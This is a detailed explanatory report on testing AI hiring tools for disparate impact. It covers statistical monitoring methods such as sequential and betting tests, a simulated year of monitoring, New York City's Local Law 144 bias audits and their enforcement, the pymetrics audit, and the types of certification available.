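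Upstart's monitor treated an alternative as equivalent if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty around the original model's result. Upstart objected that the alternative would reduce its model's accuracy unacceptably, and the two sides never agreed. The monitor's approach is sensible when there are plenty of data, but the range widens as the sample shrinks, so a small test could make a serious loss look like no loss. The insurer could instead decide in advance to accept up to 1 percent fewer good handlers, a limit anyone can check. Model B loses 4 out of 640, or about 0.6 percent, which is within that limit.

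### Whether choosing a model by group outcomes is disparate treatment

Choosing model B creates a different legal risk because the insurer looked at results by sex before deciding. Black and colleagues argue that comparing models this way is lawful, since no decision about an individual depends on that person's group. They contrast this with the college admissions policies that the Supreme Court struck down in 2023, under which race could decide whether an applicant got in. But they accept that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns.

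The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view. It considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance, and it cites an appeals court decision that applied similar reasoning to sex. But in the same opinion, the Office says that an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can support a strong inference of discrimination. An employer cannot know it is refusing such an alternative unless someone has compared the models' results by group. The Office does not explain how an employer may act on that comparison without being accused of changing the balance on purpose.

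A vendor may be in a better legal position if it compares models before any applicant receives a score than if it replaces a model to change the results of a hiring round. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court faulted New Haven for acting after the exam, but said that an employer may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity. Using group outcomes to choose between two almost equally accurate models is easier to defend than requiring a fixed ratio, as pymetrics did, because a fixed ratio can force a vendor to accept a less accurate model.

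The insurer's reason for choosing a model also matters. Model B advances 40 fewer men than model A, and one of those 40 might sue. The insurer could answer that it dropped career gaps because they barely improved its predictions, and that it applied the same model and cut-off to everyone. If it had chosen model D, it would have to explain why it gave up 56 good handlers, and its only reason might be a higher impact ratio.

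## Repeating the assessment after deployment

Model B's impact ratio of 0.86 was calculated for one version of the model, one cut-off and one set of past applicants. If the insurer adopts the model, any of these can change once recruiters start using it. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022), a design for a monitoring system, distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift, the live data come to differ from the training data, as they might if a rival insurer closed and its staff all applied at once. In concept drift, the same facts about a person come to mean something different. If the insurer moved its claims work from telephone to chat, call-center experience might stop predicting good work, even though the résumés looked the same.

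### What can invalidate an earlier result

| What changes | Example | Who knows first | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer replaces the language model behind a screener | Developer or vendor | Matched applications, and recent applications through both versions |
| Instructions | The employer tells the screener to be highly selective | Whoever edits them | The same |
| Cut-off | The employer raises it from 70 to 80 | Employer | Impact ratios, using saved scores |
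| Applicant pool | The employer advertises on a new job board | Employer | Impact ratios for the new applicants |
| Job | The employer uses the claims model to hire fraud investigators | Employer | Everything, including validity |
| Use of scores | Recruiters stop reading below the top 50 | Recruiters | Impact ratios after the recruiter's decision |

A new model version needs a full set of tests, even if the old one failed on only one characteristic. In the matched tests by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B had no significant racial gap but significantly favored women. A vendor that switched to this model to fix a racial gap and retested only for race would have missed the gender gap.

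A change of cut-off is the easiest change to check, because the employer can apply the new cut-off to scores it already has. Ghosh and colleagues propose comparing the groups' scores across the whole scale instead of at a single cut-off. Their method sorts each group's scores, divides them into equal bins such as tenths, and subtracts one group's average in each bin from the other's. If the top tenth of men averaged 88 and the top tenth of women 82, the employer would know that a high cut-off was risky before setting one.

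A tool can also change its own applicant pool. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of voice assistants that work less well for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using the product, the data contain even fewer of them and the bias grows. In hiring, older people who expect a rejection might stop applying. The selection rate among those who still apply could look acceptable, so a monitor should track how many people apply from each group as well as how many advance.

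### Tests after a change and tests on a schedule

A known change to the system should trigger a test before it affects applicants. For a new model, the vendor can run last quarter's applications through the old and new versions and compare who advances. This takes hours. Because the applicants are the same, any difference beyond the system's ordinary random variation comes from the model.

Scheduled tests are meant to detect changes that nobody announces, such as shifts in the applicant pool or in recruiters' habits, and updates the vendor hasn't disclosed. To check for such updates, an employer can submit the same 200 invented résumés every week and compare the scores with those from earlier weeks. If the version label hasn't changed but the scores differ by more than they usually do between identical runs, the employer has reason to contact the vendor.

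Scheduled tests and tests triggered by a system change are both necessary. A triggered test depends on someone reporting the change, and a monthly schedule lets a bad update run for weeks before anyone looks at it.

### The monitoring cycle

1. Log each decision with its model version. The vendor's software does this automatically, and the employer adds what the recruiter did.
2. Update the group counts for each job. The employer usually does this, because it holds the applicants' answers about sex, race and age.
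3. Test the counts. An analyst or outside auditor follows a written plan that sets the groups, the schedule and the alarm level in advance.
4. Investigate any alarm. The vendor and employer work out whether the model, the cut-off, the pool or the recruiters changed.
5. Correct the cause. This falls to whoever controls it, so the vendor repairs the model and the employer resets the cut-off.
6. Retest. Someone other than the person who made the correction should do this.
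7. Record the result, including alarms that turned out to be false.

Henzinger and colleagues point out that using a monitor doesn't require knowing how the decision-maker works, which makes monitors suitable for an independent watchdog. An auditor could therefore run steps 2 and 3 without seeing the vendor's code, as long as the records are complete.

For each application, the records should contain:

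- an applicant number, the job and the date
- the application as the model received it
- the versions of the model and the instructions, along with any settings
- the score, the cut-off in force that day and the tool's recommendation
- the recruiter's decision and the final outcome
- the applicant's self-reported sex and race and date of birth, stored where recruiters and the model cannot see them

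Employers often keep applicants' scores but discard the cut-off or the model version, and without those nobody can later tell which change caused a disparity. The vendor also needs the original applications to run past applicants through a new model.

The Uniform Guidelines call for impact records for each job and a determination of impact at least once a year, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). An employer that has many applicants and uses a procedure often may keep the information for only a sample, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on impact* (2008). National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projects that the rescission of the Guidelines' interpretive parts will take effect in January 2027. A separate federal rule generally requires private employers to keep personnel records for one year, or until any related charge or lawsuit ends.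 The EEOC's proposal to end its workforce reports left that rule in place, according to the law firm Reed Smith. One year is short for monitoring, because comparing this July with last July takes at least 13 months of records.

### False alarms and missed changes

Testing more often creates a statistical problem. Suppose a tool treats men and women alike and the insurer tests each month's new applicants at the 5 percent level. Each test has a 95 percent chance of raising no alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

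*1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46*

If an insurer tests an unbiased hiring system every week on new data, at the 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93 percent. If it instead retests the running total each month, the tests overlap and the chance falls to roughly 20 percent, which is still four times the stated rate.

Small monthly samples cause the opposite problem. To detect a difference between selection rates s₁ and s₂ with 80 percent power, which means catching it four times in five, a two-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about this many applicants in each group:

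*n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂))]² ÷ (s₁ − s₂)²*

Here p is the average of the two rates. For rates of 50 and 40 percent, n is about 390. With only 60 men and 60 women a month, a test would detect that difference about one time in five.

Many jobs never reach 390 in a month. Judging by the published totals, the pymetrics positions studied by Bommasani and colleagues each received an average of only about 90 applications over four years from people who identified as Black. For most such jobs, the employer has to collect evidence over many months or combine evidence from jobs that share a model.

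### Dividing the permitted error among planned checks

The simplest remedy for false alarms is to divide the 5 percent among the planned checks. With twelve checks, each gets 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.4 percent, so z has to reach 2.87 instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole year to at most 5 percent, but detecting a difference between 50 and 40 percent in a single month then takes about 680 applicants per group.

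The shares do not have to be equal. An insurer that expects a new model in July could save most of the 5 percent for August and September. If nobody knows how many checks there will be, the first can get 2.5 percent and each later check half as much as the one before. The total never exceeds 5 percent, but by month seven the share is only 0.04 percent, so a late change has to be very large to raise an alarm.

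### Sequential likelihood-ratio tests

A sequential test, a method from the 1940s, adds up evidence as applicants arrive and stops when there is enough. The insurer could pair each new man with the next woman who applies for the same job. If both advance or neither does, the pair provides no evidence of which sex the tool favors. If only one advances and the tool treats the sexes equally, that person is a man half the time. If 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women advance, that person is a man 60 percent of the time, because only the man advances in 30 percent of pairs (0.5 × 0.6) and only the woman in 20 percent (0.5 × 0.4).

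The likelihood ratio measures how much better the second explanation fits the results than the first does. It is multiplied by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, for each pair in which only the man advances, and by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, for each pair in which only the woman does. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power, the test reports a disparity when the logarithm of the ratio reaches ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05), or 2.77. It clears the tool when the logarithm falls to ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95), or −1.56.

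*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses these limits for an auditor who can only query a system and see its outputs. The test allows a gap of up to five percentage points. After every query, it compares how well the data can be explained by a gap above five points with how well they can be explained by a gap within that limit. The researchers tried the test on models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, ran each audit 20 times, and allowed up to 4,000 queries.

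| Measure | True gap between the sexes (points) | Average queries | Runs with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, first data set | 17.2 | 191 | 0% |
| Selection rates, second data set | 9.2 | 2,349 | 25% |
| Equal opportunity, first data set | 8.2 | 2,492 | 70% |
| Equal opportunity, first data set | 7.5 | 2,751 | 80% |

Audits became much slower and less conclusive as the true gap approached the five-point limit. Access to the model's raw internal scores cut the 2,349 queries to 708, but it did not consistently improve the equal opportunity audits near the limit. An auditor who gets scores from a hiring vendor can therefore expect to save time on only some questions.

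The comparison with a fixed-size test makes the sequential method look worse than it is. The fixed-size test got both of the hard equal opportunity cases right every time, but it used all 3,362 relevant people in the data, whose results also defined the correct answer, so it could hardly have been wrong. The sequential audits of those two models never wrongly cleared either. The method is harder to justify for formal use because the researchers treat the stopping limits as working thresholds, without an exact guarantee on error rates, and because the data concern income rather than hiring.

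### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a method that does have such a guarantee. They imagine a skeptic who starts with $1 and bets on each result before seeing it. If the tool is fair, her bets gain nothing on average, so a growing fortune is evidence of a disparity. Her wealth changes after each pair of applicants:

*new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)]*

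A result is 1 if the person advances and 0 if not. λ is the share of her wealth she stakes on men doing better, and she must choose it before seeing the pair. In this example λ is 0.2.

| Pair | Man | Woman | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced | Rejected | 1.2 | $1.20 |
| 2 | Advanced | Advanced | 1.0 | $1.20 |
| 3 | Rejected | Advanced | 0.8 | $0.96 |
| 4 | Advanced | Rejected | 1.2 | $1.15 |
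| 5 | Rejected | Rejected | 1.0 | $1.15 |
| 6 | Advanced | Rejected | 1.2 | $1.38 |

She reports a disparity if her wealth ever reaches 1 ÷ 0.05, or $20. In a fair game, no strategy can turn $1 into more than $1 on average, so at most one game in 20 can reach $20. Otherwise, a player who stopped at $20 would average more than $1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 percent, even if she checks after every pair.

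With λ at 0.2, the multipliers are the same as in the likelihood-ratio test above. Betting is more flexible because the skeptic can change λ as she learns. Under the rule Chugg and colleagues use, she begins with no bet, moves toward the side that has been winning and never stakes more than half her wealth. If the true rates are 50 and 40 percent, a constant bet of 0.2 is the best choice and takes about 300 pairs on average to reach $20. If she has to learn what to bet, it takes longer. Halving the gap between the rates multiplies the number of pairs needed by at least four.

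In experiments on credit, census and health insurance data, betting almost always found a disparity sooner than repeated conventional tests corrected to have the same false-alarm rate. Without a correction, conventional tests gave far more false alarms than their stated rate. The correction used was the halving scheme, which makes late checks less likely to detect a disparity, so the experiments don't show that betting would be faster than twelve planned tests that split the allowed false-alarm rate equally.

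As with an impact ratio, each person should count only once. When a job has too few applicants to test alone, the auditor can pair applicants within each job and keep one account for all the jobs that use the same model. If an audit ends without an alarm, Chugg and colleagues also allow the auditor to use a random draw to decide whether to report a disparity. With wealth of $8, the draw could give a 40 percent chance (8 ÷ 20) of reporting one. This keeps the error rate at 5 percent, but an employer is unlikely to accept a finding that depended on chance.

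### Any difference, or a ratio below 0.8

The bets above test whether the two selection rates differ at all, so a vendor with hundreds of thousands of applicants would eventually get an alarm even for an impact ratio of 0.98. Chugg and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a tolerance from the difference in each pair. With a tolerance of 0.05, the bets make money on average only if the gap is more than five percentage points.

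A similar change tests the ratio:

*new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (0.8 × man's result − woman's result)]*

λ must be positive here. If the women's true rate is at least 80 percent of the men's, the bet loses money or breaks even on average, and $20 remains a valid threshold.

Proving that a ratio is below 0.8 can take far more data than proving that a difference exists. Suppose the true rates are 50 and 38 percent, a ratio of 0.76. The skeptic needs about 210 pairs on average to show that the rates differ, but about 5,900 to show that the ratio is below 0.8, because 0.76 is so close to the threshold. At 200 pairs a month, collecting 5,900 would take almost two and a half years.

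An insurer shouldn't wait that long, because the four-fifths rule applies to the ratio observed in the records and doesn't require proof that the long-run ratio is below 0.8. A sensible plan is to investigate when the test shows any difference, or a difference above a small tolerance, and to use the observed ratio to judge how serious the problem is.

A monitor can also report a range for the ratio. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) build monitors that update this range after every decision. They distinguish a range that has, say, a 95 percent chance of being right at any one check from a range that has a 95 percent chance of being right at all checks, including future ones. The second kind is wider, but an employer that watches a dashboard all year needs it, because someone who looks at the first kind every day will eventually see a misleading range.

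### One simulated year

In this invented year, 200 men and 200 women apply to the insurer each month. The tool advances half of each group until an update at the start of month seven lowers the women's true rate to 38 percent. The monthly counts vary around those rates by chance. The last column gives the number of pairs in which only the man advanced, then the number in which only the woman did.

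| Month | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's rate ÷ men's | z | Man only / woman only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 103 | 1.07 | −0.7 | 47 / 54 |
| 2 | 108 | 99 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 53 / 44 |
| 3 | 101 | 92 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 56 / 47 |
| 4 | 110 | 89 | 0.81 | 2.1 | 61 / 40 |
| 5 | 93 | 105 | 1.13 | −1.2 | 46 / 58 |
| 6 | 99 | 107 | 1.08 | −0.8 | 44 / 52 |
| 7 | 94 | 77 | 0.82 | 1.7 | 58 / 41 |
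| 8 | 104 | 78 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 64 / 38 |
| 9 | 92 | 81 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 54 / 43 |
| 10 | 109 | 68 | 0.62 | 4.1 | 72 / 31 |
| 11 | 103 | 83 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 61 / 41 |
| 12 | 97 | 70 | 0.72 | 2.7 | 62 / 35 |

Over the whole year, 1,206 of 2,400 men and 1,052 of 2,400 women advanced. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule. The gap is statistically significant (z = 4.5), but the annual total doesn't show that it began in month seven, because it combines a ratio of 0.98 before the update with one of 0.76 after it.

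Monthly tests at the usual 1.96 threshold raise a false alarm in month four, miss the problem in month seven, and detect it in month eight. Dividing the 5 percent significance level among the twelve months removes the false alarm but delays the first real alarm until month ten.

For the betting test, suppose the insurer keeps λ at 0.2 and checks the skeptic's wealth at the end of each month. If the vendor announces the update, the insurer starts a new account with $1 in month seven. By the end of that month, the account has grown by a factor of 1.2⁵⁸ × 0.8⁴¹, to $4.16. By the end of month eight, it holds about $101, well past $20.

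An account opened in month one does much worse, because six fair months reduce it to a small fraction of a cent and it doesn't pass $20 until month eleven. A likelihood-ratio test that could clear the tool would have done so by the end of month one, ending the monitoring.

If the vendor changes the model without telling anyone, the insurer doesn't know when to restart. The insurer can instead split the original dollar into twelve equal parts and start betting with one more part each month. The combined bet is still fair, so the threshold stays at $20. In this example, the total is about $11 after month eight and $14 after month nine, and it passes $20 in month ten. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) also uses restarts in a method for monitoring credit models each month.

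The next table compares the methods. The shortfall is how many more women would have advanced since the update if women had advanced at the men's rate.

| Method | First alarm after the update | Women's shortfall by then | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual total | Month 12 | 142 | None |
| Monthly tests, no correction | Month 8 | 43 | Month 4 |
| Monthly tests, error divided by 12 | Month 10 | 95 | None |
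| Betting from month 1 | Month 11 | 115 | None |
| Betting, one-twelfth added each month | Month 10 | 95 | None |
| Betting, restarted at the update | Month 8 | 43 | None |

In another year with the same true rates, these alarms could come a month or more earlier or later, and the two in month ten were largely due to that month's unusually large gap. The method that gave an early alarm and no false one combined the betting test with a notice from the vendor. Without the notice, the betting test was no faster than ordinary monthly tests with a correction, so a contract that requires vendors to announce updates may help more than a better statistical method.

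Restarting also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a vendor updates its model every month and starts a new account each time with a $20 threshold, the chance of a false alarm in a year is again as high as 46 percent. An employer that expects four updates can raise the threshold to $80, which the restarted account would still have passed in month eight.

### Correcting and retesting

After the alarm in month eight, the insurer first needs to find out what changed. The new model advanced 155 of 400 women in months seven and eight, and the vendor can run the applications from those months through the old model. If the old model would have advanced about 200 of the women, the update explains the drop. If it would also have advanced about 155, the applicants have changed, and restoring the old model won't help. The insurer should calculate the same figures for the recruiters' decisions, since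 recruiters may have reacted to the new scores.

If the update caused the disparity, the quickest correction is to restore the old version for everyone while the vendor looks for the fault. Title VII prohibits giving women extra points or a lower cut-off. The insurer also has to decide what to do about people the faulty version rejected. It can rescore every applicant from those months, men and women alike, and if any jobs are still open, reconsider those who now pass. Rescoring is easier to defend if the vendor has found a specific error, such as a misread date, than if the disparity is the only reason for it.

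One good month after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. After the false alarm in month four, the women's selection rate rose from 44.5 to 52.5 percent in month five, although nobody had changed anything. An insurer that had adjusted the tool in between would probably have credited the adjustment for the rise. Poor results in a month that raises an alarm tend to be partly due to chance, so the next month's results are usually better even without a correction.

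The retest should therefore begin with applications that weren't used to find or fix the fault. The vendor can run another period's applications through the corrected version and repeat the matched tests in the same week. Live monitoring then starts again with a new account. A first month without an alarm doesn't show that the gap has closed. The insurer needs about 770 applicants per group, or almost four months of applications at its current pace, to estimate the difference in selection rates to within five percentage points.

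The final record should give the date of the alarm, the test and threshold, the versions involved, the cause, the correction and the retest results. It should also include the false alarm in month four and what the insurer did about it. If the insurer kept only the alarms that led to a correction, an auditor could not work out how often the monitor is wrong.

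## What annual audits and certificates establish

Applicants, regulators and most buyers may see a bias audit on a website or a certificate in a vendor's sales material, but they never see an employer's monitoring records. The best audits to study are those done under New York City's Local Law 144, which was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools and makes employers publish the results.

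### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's law covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen people for hiring or promotion. For employers, it applies only to jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time and to fully remote jobs attached to one, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers screening at any stage, but not tools that search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, because those people haven't applied for a specific position.

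Coverage also depends on how much weight the employer gives the score. Under the final rule of the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The insurer would need an audit if it gave the score 40 percent of the weight and work history and an interview 30 percent each, but not if it weighted all three equally.

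A covered employer has three main duties.

1. It must have an independent auditor assess the tool no more than a year before using it, and renew the audit every year.
2. It must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people of unknown sex or race, each group's size, rate and impact ratio, and the date it began using the tool. This summary must stay online for at least six months after the tool's last use.
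3. It must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain how to request another selection process. It doesn't have to provide one.

The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability.

Auditors normally use the employer's own records, but they may combine records from several employers or, if there are too few records, use test data. They must not guess an applicant's race from their name when that information is missing. An employer that never asks applicants for their sex or race will therefore probably have to rely on other employers' records or on test data.

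A poor ratio has no consequence under this law. The department says the law requires no specific action after an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer with a ratio of 0.50 complies if it posts the ratio on time, and posting late is a violation whatever the ratio. The New York City Council's text sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation.

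### Who may audit

An auditor is not independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, if they work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or if they have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

An auditor who reports low ratios may lose clients. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) cite research on air pollution that found false data from outside auditors as well as from the companies they checked. Wright and colleagues could not determine whether anything similar happens in New York. The rule also doesn't specify how auditors should get access to a tool. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, it leaves that question to auditors or standards bodies, along with much of what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

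### Why a missing audit proves little

Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students searched for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

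The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, or might give the tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It might have hidden the audit in an obscure part of its website, or never commissioned one. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

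Published audits may be unusually favorable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the students' collection were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

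Employers also have a financial incentive to withhold poor results. Wright and colleagues calculate that the penalty for not posting an audit could reach $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500). A published low ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The auditors' recollections of suppressed reports are a good reason not to treat published audits as a fair sample of the tools in use, though without a count, nobody knows how common suppression is.

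### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examines a larger collection: 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024, that contain 116 separate audits. The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding them. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits, and every low ratio came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

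This result can be consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386 because the two studies count different things. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two by sex, seven by race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3 percent of ratios were low and they were spread at random, about 42 percent of full audits would contain at least one. A buyer told that "98 percent of ratios passed" should therefore ask how many audits passed on every ratio.

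Missing information makes many of the ratios uncertain. In 83 percent of audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far a group's selection rate could move if everyone with missing information belonged to that group:

*lowest rate = known members who advanced ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)*

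*highest rate = (known members who advanced + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)*

Suppose 90 of 200 women advance, the men's rate is 50 percent, and 50 applicants have no recorded sex. The reported ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 36 percent and the ratio 0.72. If they all advanced, the ratio would be 1.12.

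By this method, 70 percent of the reported ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers instead divided them among the groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent. Some audits therefore can't rule out ratios below 0.8, though these calculations don't show that the tools had such disparities.

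Test data, used in about 16 percent of the reports, caused a more basic problem. In some cases, the auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so the ratios will tend toward 1 whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Such an audit may satisfy the rule, which sets no quality requirements for test data, but a buyer learns nothing about the product from it.

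Many reports also omit details readers need to connect the figures to a tool in use. The researchers couldn't find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86 percent of audits, or the type of job in 62 percent. Some employers appeared to have posted the same results as other employers. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, probably drew on the same underlying analyses. The rules allow pooled data, so this may not be a violation, but readers can't tell how much of the evidence concerns the employer that posted the report.

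The annual schedule was also irregular. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13. Some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous year's results.

Despite these gaps, some vendors and auditors made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases," but the public version of the audit gave no group sizes. One auditor said that tools had "passed," even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

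### How the city has enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 through June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective," according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

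Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Their employer, DCI, sells such audits, so it has a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. Its consulting group also produced the HireVue reports with duplicate results.

One company could account for several of the 17 potential violations, so fewer than 17 of the 32 companies may have broken the law. The sample came from lists of companies that had published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Comptroller's staff therefore found these problems among employers that had at least tried to comply in public, and the result can't be used to estimate how many others should have posted an audit and did not.

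The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 line, 75 percent never reached the department responsible for it. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants may also be unable to tell whether the law covers a tool they have encountered, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance.

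Enforcement actions had been rare, according to Timko and Schmidt, and the department had not checked whether employers fixed the problems. Wright and colleagues believed the law did not allow the department to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller later concluded that the department could do so but rarely did.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its commitments going into 2026 included better handling of complaints, technical help with reviewing audits, monitoring of the yearly deadline, and interviews and demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. Employers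 can therefore expect closer scrutiny of the audits they post, but may still escape attention if they post nothing and nobody complains.

### The outside audit of pymetrics

Wilson and colleagues' audit of pymetrics was far more thorough than New York requires, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents it as an example of accountable AI done well. Yet Bommasani and colleagues later found disparate impact on Black applicants in about one in ten of the vendor's live positions they tested. Both results can be right because the auditors answered a narrower question.

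pymetrics paid for the work through a grant to Northeastern University. The university received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings, and payment did not depend on the result. The auditors published the contract and the budget, and kept their planned tests secret from the company. They could publish unfavorable findings after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Four pymetrics employees are among the eight authors of the peer-reviewed paper, which states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

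Those are good protections against a company buying a favorable result. The company had more influence over the audit's scope than over its findings. The auditors agreed beforehand not to challenge its use of the four-fifths rule, its choice of groups or its decision to test models after training, and not to examine combinations of sex and race. Separately, they did not study whether the games predicted job performance or review the company's yearly tests of models already in use.

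Their access was unusual. They spent a day with staff and received internal documents and source code. They also received eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One was a blank template, and the other seven recorded how pymetrics had built models for real clients:

- pymetrics picked five at random from work completed in the previous six months.
- It chose a sixth because the client had requested extensive changes to the disparate impact test.
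- The seventh came with the data used to train and test the model, and the auditors concentrated on it.

The auditors inspected how seven models were built but had the full data for only one. They also watched a data scientist build and release a model, which helped confirm that the code they had seen was the code in use.

The auditors examined whether pymetrics's standard process, as the company said, released a model only if it passed the four-fifths rule on a reference set of past players. They concluded that it did. They also noticed that the software didn't stop an employee from uploading an untested model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

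The same model can pass a bias test on a reference set and fail it on a job's applicants. Suppose a model recommends 60 percent of recent graduates and 40 percent of experienced workers, whatever their race. In the reference set, half of the White players and half of the Black players are recent graduates, so the model recommends 50 percent of each group, a ratio of 1.00. For one job, 80 percent of White applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants are recent graduates, so the model recommends 56 percent of the White applicants and 44 percent of the Black applicants, and the ratio falls to 0.79.

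Nobody has shown that the disparities at pymetrics arose this way, but its reference set made something similar possible. The company deliberately included equal numbers of people from each racial group, and no employer's applicants come in those proportions or with the same mix of backgrounds.

Seven models are also too few to reliably reveal an occasional problem. Suppose 10.6 percent of all models had a disparate impact on Black applicants, and the auditors had tested seven models on their live applicants. The chance that none of the seven had a disparate impact would be 0.894⁷, or about 46 percent. The auditors would have needed to test 27 models to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that did.

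The pymetrics audit would not have met New York's minimum, because it reported no ratios for live applicants or for combined groups. But a New York audit need not involve source code. A New York audit might not have caught the problem either, since the vendor's merged results by race passed the four-fifths rule.

### Four kinds of certification

Vendors may describe any of the following as certification, although each answers a different question.

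| Type | What it examines | Who does it | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit under Local Law 144 | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | An independent auditor | After one year |
| Product certificate | Whether a product meets a certifier's list of criteria | A private certifier | On the certifier's terms |
| Management-system certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages its AI work | A certification body | Usually after three years, with yearly checks in between |
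| Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act | Whether a system meets the Act's legal requirements | For recruitment tools, the vendor itself | No fixed date, but a substantial modification requires a new one |

How much a product certificate establishes depends on its criteria. One certifier might examine selection rates for a named version, while another might only read the vendor's documents. To know what was certified, the buyer needs the criteria, the version and the test results.

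ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. An assessor checks, for example, whether the company assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them and corrects problems it finds. A vendor with good procedures is more likely to notice a disparity, but the standard sets no minimum impact ratio, so a certified vendor can still sell a tool that fails the four-fifths rule. The information security program at pymetrics complied with a comparable standard, ISO/IEC 27001, and had outside security audits twice a year, but those audits had no bearing on which candidates its games recommended.

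Under the EU AI Act, a vendor must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market. For recruitment tools, the vendor checks its own system and documentation, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe. The Act doesn't require an outside laboratory to test recruitment tools, though buyers may assume that one has.

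### Testing duties elsewhere

Few laws besides New York's require a yearly audit. Several states instead hold employers responsible for discriminatory outcomes and let them decide how to test.

| Place | Testing duty | Interval | Does the law cover age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Independent audit of impact ratios | Yearly | No |
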